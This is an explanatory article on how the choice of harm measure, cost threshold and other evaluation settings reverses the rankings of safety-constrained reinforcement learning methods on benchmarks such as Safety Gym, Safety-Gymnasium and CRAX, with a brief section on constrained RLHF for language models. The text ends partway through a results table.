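# How evaluation choices change which safety-constrained learning method ranks first

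## What a comparison of safety-constrained methods measures

Safety-constrained learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to do a task well while keeping a measured harm below a set limit. Most of the work is in reinforcement learning, where an agent, such as a simulated robot, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to language models, training them to be helpful while limiting how harmful their answers are. Papers in both areas compare methods and report which did best. These rankings depend both on the methods and on the evaluator's choices about what to count as harm, where to set the limit, how often to repeat the training, and how to combine the results. Changing one of these choices can reverse the order of two methods.

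### The constrained problem

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one sequence of steps from start to finish, and the return is its total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number at each step, the cost, which measures harm. In a typical navigation task, the cost is 1 for each step a robot spends in a danger zone and 0 otherwise. The cost of an episode is the sum of the costs of its steps.

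The standard formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and $d$ is the cost threshold. The task does not determine $d$. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the OpenAI paper that proposed this framework as the field's standard, describes the threshold as a setting that a person selects.

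Ray and colleagues argue against simply subtracting harm from reward, because the designer would have to pick the size of the penalty with no way to check before training which size will give the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a threshold, the designer can state the requirement directly. They also argue that safety saturates, meaning that beyond some point, less cost no longer makes a system usefully safer. The formula has that assumption built in, since with a threshold of 25, a policy at cost 24 and a policy at cost 2 satisfy the constraint equally well.

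Theoretical work usually discounts, multiplying the reward and cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ just below 1, while evaluators usually report plain sums as above. This difference matters when reading published numbers. For example, a policy that incurs an average cost of 0.025 per step for 1,000 steps has a plain cost of 25 but a discounted cost of about 2.5 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

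Training is also random. The network starts from random weights, the agent tries actions at random, and the simulator often shuffles the layout. A seed is the number that fixes this randomness for one training run, so "ten seeds" means ten independent runs and ten different policies. At the end of each run, the evaluator runs the policy for a batch of evaluation episodes and averages their return and cost. The evaluator then averages these results across seeds. More evaluation episodes give a more precise estimate of how good one policy is, but estimating how good the method is at producing policies requires more seeds.

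### The methods that recur

Most of the methods start from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps and uses a setting called the clip range to discourage steps that are too large. Evaluators include plain PPO, which ignores cost, to see roughly how much return is available when safety does not count. PPO-Cost is PPO with cost subtracted from reward at a fixed weight. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a large recent benchmark, uses a weight of 1.

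PPO-Lagrangian lets the weight move. The policy maximizes $J_R - \lambda J_C$, and after each round of training the algorithm updates the multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

Suppose the cost is 40, the threshold is 25 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.01. Each update then adds 0.15 to $\lambda$, so ten updates raise it from 0 to 1.5. If the cost then drops to 20, each update subtracts only 0.05, so $\lambda$ takes thirty updates to return to 0, and until then the penalty restricts an agent that is already safe. The penalty is also slow to build up, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate the constraint while the multiplier is still adapting.

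*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this update as integral control, which responds only to accumulated error and is prone to overshoot and oscillate. The paper's PID variant adds a proportional term, which responds to the current excess of cost over the threshold, and a derivative term, which responds when cost is rising. However, the user must tune three settings instead of one.

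At each update, constrained policy optimization (CPO), from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), approximates return and cost linearly around the current policy, then solves for the best small step whose predicted cost stays within the threshold. If no such step exists, it takes one that only lowers cost, as Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) explain in *CSPO*. CPO does not carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) introduced FOCOPS in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*. FOCOPS solves a similar problem over all possible policies, including ones the network cannot represent, and then moves the network as close as it can to the solution. This avoids CPO's second-order calculations, which need more computation.

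P3O, from *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), adds a penalty that is zero while the policy meets the constraint and grows in proportion to any excess. According to Belouadah and colleagues, a finite penalty factor is enough in theory if it is at least as large as the ideal Lagrange multiplier. The version in CRAX multiplies the factor by 1.1 or 0.9 during training, so the name P3O can cover somewhat different procedures.

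CRPO, from *CRPO* (2020), uses no multiplier. It takes a step that raises return if the estimated cost is within the threshold, and a step that lowers cost otherwise. PPO-Sauté, following *Saute RL* (2022), adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's observations. It aims to keep the cost of practically every episode within budget. This is stricter than the standard constraint above, which limits only the average cost.

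### The same problem in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on the judgments of people who compare its answers. A separate reward model learns to predict those judgments, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. *Safe RLHF* (2023) splits the judgments in two. A reward model learns from comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model from comparisons of harmfulness. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the problem in the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) is

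$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[c_\psi(x,y)\big] \le d.$$

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also includes a term that the short form omits, which penalizes the distance between the trained model and the model it started from.

Training a language model under a safety constraint closely resembles training a robot under one. The language model is the policy, and each answer is one episode, which receives its helpfulness and harm scores together at the last token. Safe RLHF even uses the same Lagrangian scheme, updating the model and the multiplier in turn. But while a simulator can count the steps a robot spends in a danger zone, the cost of an answer is estimated by a trained model. If that model misjudges some kind of harm, the error carries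 over into the constraint.

### The benchmarks

Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released with their 2019 paper, has 18 constrained environments that combine three simulated robots, three tasks (reach a goal, press a button, push a box) and two densities of hazards. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and each unsafe step adds 1 to the episode's total. Ray and colleagues set the threshold at 25, which allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps, and this threshold remains in common use.

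In Ray and colleagues' tests, CPO failed to meet the threshold in virtually all the environments, while the Lagrangian methods roughly kept to it. The original CPO paper had found the reverse. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failures to approximation errors and inferred that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. But they ran only three seeds per environment, and they cautioned that their hand-tuning did not show any algorithm at its best.

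Tomilin and colleagues call *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) the most widely used benchmark for safe continuous control. It includes navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym and locomotion tasks with a speed limit. Most of it simulates physics on CPUs, which makes repeated runs slow. CRAX simulates physics on GPUs, and on three tasks common to both benchmarks, its top speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium.

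That speed paid for an unusually large comparison. It covers eight tasks:

- A point robot travels between goals, circles inside a boundary, or pushes a block, in each case avoiding hazards or forbidden ground.
- A humanoid moves forward under a speed limit, or under a low ceiling.
- A six-legged "spider" walks with certain feet off the floor.
- A two-legged walker steps around hazard zones.
- A two-jointed arm reaches for a target without crossing hazards.

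Each task has three levels of difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues ran all the methods described above except CPO, eight including plain PPO, with ten seeds and 500 million steps per run. Across the 24 combinations of task and level, this came to 1,920 training runs, which took two weeks on one graphics processor. They call a policy safe when its undiscounted episode cost is below 25. Several tasks are based on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but Tomilin and colleagues made most of these harder, so scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

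The main text of the CRAX paper describes the reported figures as averages over 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy, but an appendix describes them as sums from the training episodes. The two measurements could differ, particularly for a policy close to the threshold.

### Why two numbers do not give one order

Suppose method A ends with a return of 90 and a cost of 40, and method B with a return of 70 and a cost of 20. A earns more and B does less harm. Both are Pareto-efficient, meaning that neither has a rival that is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The measurements alone therefore don't determine which method is better. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark built on industrial planning problems, warns that merging return and cost into a single score can hide the trade-off between them.

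To rank the methods, the evaluator has to add a rule. The usual rule, which CRAX uses to count wins, gives first place to the method with the highest return among those that meet the threshold. With a threshold of 25, only B qualifies. With a threshold of 50, both qualify and A wins by 20 points of return. This is a rank reversal, a change in which of two methods ranks higher that is caused by the evaluation rather than the methods.

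Ray and colleagues note that agents can be ranked in several ways, and their own rule is slightly different. Every agent that violates the constraint ranks below every agent that satisfies it. Among agents that satisfy it, one ranks above another only if it is better on either return or average cost over the whole of training, and no worse on the other. At a threshold of 25, this rule also ranks B first. At 50, it ranks A first only if A's average cost over training was no higher than B's. Otherwise, it leaves the two unranked.

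In published results, the cost limit used to judge methods can change which one ranks first. *On-Policy Algorithms*, the results listing for the open-source library OmniSafe, includes a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a point robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. With a cost limit of 25, CPO ended with a return of 20.5 and a cost of 28.8, and PPO-Sauté with a return of 7.1 and a cost of 20.0. Only PPO-Sauté meets that limit. If the same results were judged against a limit of 30, both methods would qualify and CPO would rank first, with nearly three times the return. PPO-Sauté's lead at 25 is itself uncertain, because OmniSafe reports a spread of 21.9 around its cost of 20.0.

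The invented example leaves out that most of these methods also use the threshold during training. An evaluator who changes the threshold can therefore either judge the same policies again or retrain. Judging CPO's existing policies at 30 tests only those policies, because CPO might have reached a different return and cost if it had been trained with a threshold of 30.

The threshold is one choice among several. A complete set of them, from the measure of harm to the rule for combining results, is a specification, and an evaluator meets its parts in roughly this order:

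1. What to measure as harm: the average cost of the finished policy, for instance, or the cost over all of training.
2. Where to set the threshold. In CRAX, tightening it took more return from PPO-Lagrangian than loosening it by the same amount gave back.
3. How to rescale return and cost so that tasks are comparable, and how much weight each should have.
4. How many seeds to run. The uncertainty in CRAX scores shrank quickly up to about five seeds and slowly after that.
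5. How to tune each method. On the CRAX block-pushing task, a smaller clip range was enough to lift three methods past FOCOPS.
6. How to combine many tasks into one ranking. Across CRAX, P3O has the most wins and PPO-Lagrangian is most often safe.
7. For language models, whether to limit average harm or the share of harmful answers, which prompts to use, who or what judges the answers, and how to score a refusal.

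## Choosing which measure of harm to report

An evaluator first has to turn the costs of many episodes into one figure for harm. Most papers report the mean episodic cost, the average over all episodes, which leaves out how much episodes differ. Suppose that policy A takes ten unsafe steps in every episode, never two in a row. Policy B takes no unsafe steps in 90 of 100 episodes, but in each of the other ten it spends 100 steps in a row inside a hazard. Both have a mean cost of 10, well under the usual threshold of 25. Other measures separate them, and disagree about which is safer:

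| Measure | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episodic cost | How much harm will add up over many episodes? | 10 | 10 |
| Share of episodes with any violation | How likely is the next episode to go wrong at all? | 100% | 10% |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes | How bad is a bad episode? | 10 | 100 |
| Longest run of unsafe steps | Once in danger, how long does the agent stay there? | 1 | 100 |
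| Violations accumulated during training | How much harm does the learning itself do? | depends on training | depends on training |

If one touch of a hazard wrecks the robot, policy B is much better, because it finishes nine episodes in ten without damage. If a brief touch is harmless but a long stay burns out the motors, A is better.

### Mean cost

Mean cost suits harms that average out across episodes. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, give the example of a power or bandwidth budget, where light use in one episode makes up for heavy use in another.

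An evaluator may state the constraint in discounted cost but report plain sums, as Tomilin and colleagues do. The two differ more when harm occurs later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 25 unsafe steps have a discounted cost of about 22 at the start of a 1,000-step episode but about 0.001 at the end. A method that enforced a discounted limit exactly would therefore leave late harm almost unrestricted, while the evaluator would count it in full.

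Implementations usually mix discounted and undiscounted costs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, note that their methods train the networks that predict future cost on discounted targets, while a Lagrange multiplier may respond to the full cost of recent episodes. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) calls the discounted framework problematic for CPO-style methods when the constraint is undiscounted, and derives a separate worst-case bound for average cost. Two methods may therefore score differently partly because they track different versions of cost.

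### The share of clean episodes

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a positive threshold makes no sense where any violation is a catastrophe, such as a robot colliding with a person. Their method builds on PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Each SB-TRPO update must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available within that limit (75% in the main experiments) and can use the remaining freedom to raise return.

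They compared it with ten baselines on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and 20 million steps per run. Apart from a side test with a relaxed threshold, every baseline had a threshold of 0. The results are averages over the last 50 training episodes. Besides return and cost, Wagner and colleagues report two measures of their own. For $N$ episodes with returns $R_i$ and costs $C_i$,

$$\text{safety probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[C_i=0], \qquad \text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i=0].$$

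The symbol $\mathbf{1}[C_i=0]$ equals 1 for an episode without any violation and 0 otherwise. Safety probability is thus the share of clean episodes, and safe reward is the average return with every unclean episode scored as 0. On the navigation task Point Goal, five of the methods came out as follows:

| Method | Return | Mean cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 ± 2.8 | 110 ± 28 | 0.15 ± 0.09 | 0.95 ± 0.74 |
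| FOCOPS | 6.5 ± 3.3 | 88 ± 37 | 0.34 ± 0.05 | 2.2 ± 1.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 ± 2.2 | 42 ± 18 | 0.47 ± 0.13 | 1.3 ± 1.1 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 ± 0.6 | 18 ± 6 | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 1.6 ± 0.5 |
| CPO | −1.5 ± 0.5 | 9.3 ± 8.0 | 0.86 ± 0.05 | −1.3 ± 0.4 |

CUP, which projects each update back toward the policies that meet the constraint, has the highest return of the eleven methods. It ranks below FOCOPS, SB-TRPO and PPO-Lagrangian on safe reward because 85% of its episodes score zero on that measure.

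FOCOPS has the highest safe reward even though two thirds of its episodes contain a violation. When clean episodes earn about as much as those with violations, safe reward is roughly return times safety probability. That gives 6.5 × 0.34 = 2.2 for FOCOPS and 2.4 × 0.68 = 1.6 for SB-TRPO, so a high return can make up for frequent violations. To guard against this, Wagner and colleagues let a method rank first on safe reward only if its safety probability is at least 0.5. This cutoff excludes FOCOPS and, narrowly, PPO-Lagrangian, which leaves SB-TRPO first, but a cutoff of 0.3 would put FOCOPS first.

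Safe reward also works oddly when returns are negative, because a violation then raises an episode's score to 0. On Swimmer Velocity, where a swimming robot must stay within a speed limit, PCPO, a variant of CPO, had a return of −8.2, a mean cost of 73 and 13% clean episodes. CPO did better on all three, with a return of −3.8, a cost of 0.016 and 99% clean episodes. Yet PCPO had the higher safe reward, 5 ± 10 compared with −3.8 ± 9.3 for CPO, because its episodes with violations scored 0 however low their returns were.

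Safety probability does not have that flaw, but it can disagree with mean cost. On Car Circle, a task about driving in circles without leaving a boundary, PPO-Lagrangian had a lower mean cost than CPPO-PID (PPO with the PID multiplier), at 22 ± 37 against 27 ± 55, but a smaller share of clean episodes, at 0.86 ± 0.17 against 0.91 ± 0.12. Dividing mean cost by the share of unclean episodes gives an average cost per unclean episode of about 160 for PPO-Lagrangian and about 300 for CPPO-PID, so CPPO-PID went wrong less often but more severely.

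These differences are small compared with the spreads, so neither ranking on Car Circle is reliable. Wagner and colleagues describe the spreads as standard deviations across seeds, but some are too large to be that. CPO's cost on Car Circle is 0.98 ± 6.63, and five nonnegative seed averages with a mean of 0.98 cannot have a standard deviation above about 2.2. The spreads probably also include differences between episodes or evaluations, which makes it hard to tell how much the methods differ.

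The setup also favors SB-TRPO. Wagner and colleagues chose the two measures for a method built to reach zero cost, and a threshold of 0 puts Lagrangian baselines at a disadvantage because their multiplier can then only rise. Even so, SB-TRPO's ranking depends on the measure. On Swimmer Velocity, it had a higher share of clean episodes than CUP (0.98 against 0.90) but also a higher mean cost (0.87 against 0.14).

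### The worst episodes

Counting clean episodes treats a single unsafe step and a thousand of them as the same failure. Tail measures look at severity instead. The usual one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost at rank $u$ when episodes are ordered from lowest to highest cost, so $F_C^{-1}(0.9)$ marks the start of the worst tenth. With 100 episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the evaluator averages the ten highest costs. *SteinGate* (2026) argues for including the tail in the constraint itself, because a limit on expected cost lets a policy offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs.

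Tetteh and Fleming measured how much the tail changes the picture for standard methods. They trained five methods on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and ran each finished policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. On PointGoal1, an easier version of the navigation task above, they had three runs per method and four for PPO-Lagrangian:

| Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
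| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

At a cost limit of 25, CPO ranks first by the usual rule, which uses mean cost, because no other method meets the limit. By CVaR, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes, CPO drops to fourth and no method meets the limit. CPO's worst tenth accounts for about 14 of its mean cost of 19, so its other episodes average less than 6. The corresponding average for TRPO-Lagrangian is about 40. A typical CPO episode is therefore far safer than a typical TRPO-Lagrangian episode, but CPO's worst episodes are more dangerous.

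On the harder PointGoal2, ranking by CVaR instead of mean cost reversed the order of three methods. Mean cost was 55 for SAC-Lagrangian, 58 for OQ-SAC (Tetteh and Fleming's method, which penalizes predicted tail cost) and 90 for PPO-Lagrangian, while their CVaR was 475 ± 111, 358 ± 51 and 297 ± 47, respectively. At least one pair changed places on four of the eight tasks on which Tetteh and Fleming compared these methods, though on two of those four the methods' CVaR was almost equal. With three seeds and only ten tail episodes per policy, small differences in CVaR mean little.

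An evaluator who sets a tail limit may also find that no method meets it, so none can be ranked first. None of the three methods brought CVaR under 25 on any of the four navigation tasks. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened four kinds of constraint in a separate study on PointGoal1, return fell toward zero while CVaR stayed above about 130. On locomotion tasks, by contrast, several methods met the tail limit and still earned high returns. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a method can control the tail only when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return.

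How often a policy breaks its limit and by how much can also move in opposite directions, as Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, show by splitting the average overshoot into two factors. Suppose that a share $p$ of episodes goes over budget, by $m$ on average. If every other episode counts as 0, the average overshoot across all episodes is

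$$\text{excess cost} = p \times m.$$ Kwon and colleagues studied agents that adapt to a new task from their own recent history, with fixed network weights and a budget that changes from one deployment to the next. They compared Safe AD, an existing method, with A-Lag, which adds a multiplier that adjusts during deployment.

On the task with a four-legged "ant" robot, A-Lag went over budget in 18% of episodes and Safe AD in 36%. Both had an excess cost of about 2.2, because A-Lag's overshoots averaged about 12 and Safe AD's about 6. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, A-Lag had the lower mean cost and the lower excess cost but went over budget more often (15.8% of episodes against 12.3%). On that task, an operator fined a fixed amount for every breach would prefer Safe AD, while one fined in proportion to the overshoot would prefer A-Lag.

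### Methods that differ only within episodes

In the comparisons so far, the methods differ in average return as well as in how their harm varies between episodes. Singh and colleagues tried to hold the averages fixed. They trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy source of food. In the main task, No Killing, each such kill is a violation. They compared four approaches: fixed penalties, some of which also end the episode; weighted sums of return and violations; a Lagrangian method; and a score that applies a violation budget inside each episode. With $v$ kills, return $R$ and a budget of one kill, the last approach maximizes the average of

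$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(1.5 - v)\big)\,R - v,$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth switch between 0 and 1. With a return of 34, an episode with one kill scores about 33, while an episode with two kills scores about −2. Good episodes cannot pay for a bad one, because the switch acts on each episode before any averaging.

Singh and colleagues expected all four methods to reach the same frontier of mean return against mean violations. Both quantities depend only on how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state. Any best trade-off between them is also the best result for some fixed weighting, so a well-chosen weighted sum can match a per-episode method on these two measures. In the experiment, all four methods did lie on one frontier. Any advantage of the per-episode method must therefore be in how it distributes violations between episodes.

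To look for one, they compared agents with nearly equal returns, using three seeds and about 2,400 evaluation episodes for each. They counted every kill because the game's achievement flags record only the first kill of each species in an episode, which would have understated the number of kills in the worst episodes.

| Method | Return | Episodes with any kill | Episodes with two or more | Mean kills, worst 10% |
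|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 ± 0.07 |
| Lagrangian | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 ± 0.03 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 ± 0.20 |

The per-episode method has the lightest tail, but the Lagrangian has more clean episodes. The per-episode budget allows one kill, and agents often used it. The Lagrangian's tail is also only slightly heavier, by about one kill per ten bad episodes. The weighted sum is clearly worse, though its slightly higher return makes that comparison less exact. A weighted-sum agent that could see its running totals did not match the per-episode agent's tail, which suggests that the difference came from the objective rather than the extra information.

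A second task limited how much wood the agent could harvest. On this task, the worst tenth averaged 1.14 violations for the per-episode method and 3.73 for the Lagrangian. That gap is much larger, but one seed collapsed in training, and Singh and colleagues consider the task a weaker test because their penalty gave agents little reason to use the budget.

### Long runs of unsafe steps

Episode totals also hide when the unsafe steps occurred. Twenty separate brushes with a hazard and one stay of twenty steps both cost 20. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For an episode $\tau$ with $l_\tau$ steps, let $d_\tau^{\max}$ be its longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. For each batch $D$ of training episodes, they take the worst ratio, then average over batches:

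$$\mathrm{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\right].$$

On Circle2D-3, a small navigation task designed for the study, CPO had the same average cost per step over training (0.11) as WCSAC, a version of SAC-Lagrangian that limits CVaR instead of mean cost. The study also measured the longest unsafe run in each third of training, keeping only the worst 10% of batches. In the last third, that run filled about 20% of an episode for CPO and 50% for WCSAC.

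On a Safety-Gymnasium circling task, SAC-Lagrangian had nearly twice the cost per step of TRPO-Lagrangian (0.33 against 0.17) but a much lower EMCC in the last third (0.21 against 0.58). The EMCC result is weaker than it looks because TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch and SAC-Lagrangian only one, and the maximum of 20 episodes tends to be higher than the value from one. The same bias worked against CPO in the first comparison, where CPO had ten episodes per batch and WCSAC had one, so CPO's advantage there is more convincing. Both comparisons used three seeds.

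Dividing by episode length also helps account for agents that fall over early, whose total cost looks low because they have little time to accumulate it. In the first third of training on a hopping robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower episode costs than SAC-LB, a soft actor-critic method that uses a barrier function instead of a multiplier. But its episodes were much shorter, and its EMCC was higher (0.85 against 0.76).

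But a policy with a low EMCC can still be unsafe. On three of the four Circle2D tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to take the shortest path through the forbidden area. Its unsafe stretches were short, but its final cost was about 9, above the limit of 5. EMCC suits systems in which damage builds up during continuous exposure, and it should be reported with a measure of total cost.

### Harm during training

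Final scores leave out what happened on the way. If training takes place in a simulator, as Wagner and colleagues assume, violations during training hurt nobody. If a robot learns on a factory floor, they may matter more than the final policy's cost. Tomilin and colleagues computed two measures from the CRAX training curves, one for speed of learning and one for harm:

$$\text{reward efficiency} = \frac{1}{T}\int_{0}^{T}\frac{R(t)}{R_{\text{best}}}\,dt,$$

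$$\text{cumulative violation} = \frac{1}{T}\int_{0}^{T}\max\left(\frac{C(t)}{d}-1,\;0\right)dt.$$

$R(t)$ and $C(t)$ are the measured return and cost after $t$ of the $T$ training steps, and $d$ is the cost threshold. $R_{\text{best}}$ is the best final return on the task among the compared methods, excluding plain PPO. Reward efficiency is the average return over training divided by $R_{\text{best}}$, so it can change when an evaluator adds or removes a method.

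Cumulative violation is the average overshoot as a fraction of the threshold. With a threshold of 25, a method that has a cost of 50 for the first fifth of training and 20 afterward scores 0.2. A method with a cost of 30 throughout also scores 0.2, even though it never becomes safe, so the measure cannot replace the final cost. Because it is calculated from average costs, it can also miss dangerous single episodes, just as the mean does.

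Tomilin and colleagues reported both measures for four methods on the easiest level of each task. P3O had the highest mean efficiency at 0.59, ahead of PPO-Lagrangian at 0.51 and PPO with the PID multiplier at 0.48. But P3O also violated the constraint most during training on every task with violations except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, its average overshoot was larger than the threshold itself. The PID version violated the constraint less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either had violations, as it should, because it damps the multiplier. The two finished with similar scores.

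On Humanoid Velocity, all four methods were within the cost limit at the end of training, so they would all look safe in a table of final costs. Only FOCOPS stayed within the limit throughout training, and it barely learned the task.

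## Setting the cost threshold

After choosing a measure of harm, the evaluator sets a limit on it. The same number, such as 25, is usually both the target during training and the pass mark for the finished policies, but an evaluator can change one without the other. Any reader with a results table can apply a new pass mark without further computing, while changing the target means running every method again.

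Which of these is appropriate depends on the decision. An operator choosing among finished policies for a site with a limit of 30 should move the pass mark to 30. A developer about to train a policy for that site needs results from methods retrained with a target of 30.

### Why costs settle near the threshold

Lagrangian methods tend to finish close to the threshold they trained with. Below the threshold, the weakening penalty lets the policy take on more cost for more return, and above it, the growing penalty pushes cost back down. A positive multiplier stops moving only when the cost equals the threshold. In the exact solution, the best policy $\pi^*$ and its multiplier $\lambda^*$ satisfy

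$$\lambda^*\,\big(J_C(\pi^*) - d\big) = 0,$$

so either the multiplier is zero and the constraint makes no difference, or the cost is exactly $d$.

The CRAX results on Point Goal fit this closely. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the learning rate and other general settings, cost stayed between 23.3 and 25.0 for PPO-Lagrangian and between 24.8 and 25.2 for FOCOPS, which also adjusts a multiplier.

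Whether a method passes a strict pass mark at the same number is then nearly a matter of chance. Suppose methods A and B both have a true cost of exactly 25, and A gets a higher reward. Noise puts each measured cost below 25 half the time, independently of the other. A ranks first whenever it passes, which is half the time. B ranks first when A fails and B passes, which is a quarter of the time. In the remaining quarter, neither qualifies. Running more seeds reduces the noise but doesn't change these odds, because both true costs equal the pass mark.

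Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that policies close to the limit are also fragile. Near the threshold, a small error in predicting cost can cause a violation, whereas an error in predicting reward only lowers performance somewhat. In their simplified driving task, which penalizes speeds above 10, a policy trained only on examples of driving at 10 kept overcorrecting and breaking the limit. A policy that also learned from slower driving stayed under it.

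Not every Lagrangian run ends at the threshold. On the easiest level of Humanoid Velocity, where plain PPO had a cost of 1,153, PPO-Lagrangian finished at 12.0, less than half the threshold.

### How far the pass mark has to move

The Point Goal results below cover the six CRAX methods that take cost into account, leaving out PPO-Sauté, whose costs of 94 and 191 exceed every threshold discussed here. Level 1 is the easiest and Level 3 is the hardest.

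| Method | Level 1 return | Level 1 cost | Level 3 return | Level 3 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | 63.6 | 26.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 34.0 | 24.9 | 8.6 | 26.0 |
| P3O | 33.6 | 25.2 | 56.0 | 23.5 |
| CRPO | 33.2 | 24.8 | 12.1 | 25.9 |
| PPO-Cost | 27.1 | 10.2 | 14.8 | 87.5 |

At Level 1, four different methods rank first as the cost threshold moves from 24.5 to 25.2. At a threshold of 25, PPO-Lagrangian ranks first because FOCOPS exceeds it by 0.1. At 25.2, FOCOPS leads by almost 3 points of return. At 24.85, CRPO leads, and at 24.5 only PPO-Cost qualifies.

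The measurements are too imprecise for distinctions that fine. With ten seeds, the uncertainty on this task was about 5%, which is more than one unit of cost. Tomilin and colleagues also ran FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian with the same settings in a smaller test, with three seeds and 300 million steps. In that test, FOCOPS had a cost of 24.8 and a return of 36.8, while PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 23.8 and a return of 33.9. Both costs were below the same pass mark of 25, so FOCOPS would have ranked first because of its higher return.

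At Level 3, FOCOPS ranks first with a cost threshold of 27, and P3O ranks first with a threshold of 25. At 23, P3O also fails to meet the threshold, and PPO-Lagrangian ranks first with an eighth of P3O's return. The gaps in cost between these methods are wider than at Level 1, but the results table gives no intervals for them.

FOCOPS may still be able to meet a limit of 25 on this task. It overshot its target by 1.6, so a developer could train it with a target of 23 and evaluate it against the limit of 25. If it overshot by the same amount again, its cost would be 24.6, and it would beat P3O unless the tighter target lowered its return by more than 7.6 points. P3O might also get a higher return if trained with a target of 27. Tomilin and colleagues did not run either test.

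Some exclusions reflect a substantial difference in harm. On Humanoid Velocity at Level 3, CRPO had a return of 2,846 and a cost of 36.3. Among methods with a cost under 25, PPO with the PID multiplier had the highest return, 903, at a cost of 4.2. An evaluator who accepts a cost of 40 can get about three times the return, but whether that justifies the higher cost depends on what the harm is.

### What retraining does to the order

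Wagner and colleagues ran their main comparison with a threshold of 0, then retrained four baselines at 15. The four were CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO (an early Lagrangian method), and C-TRPO, which changes how CPO measures the size of an update so that every permitted update gives a safe policy. The table gives safe reward (average return with unclean episodes scored as 0), with the share of clean episodes in brackets.

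| Method | Car Circle, threshold 0 | Car Circle, threshold 15 | Point Goal, threshold 0 | Point Goal, threshold 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 (81%) | 6.8 (44%) | 0.09 (79%) | −0.18 (82%) |
| RCPO | 10 (90%) | 9.4 (61%) | −0.01 (85%) | 1.0 (71%) |
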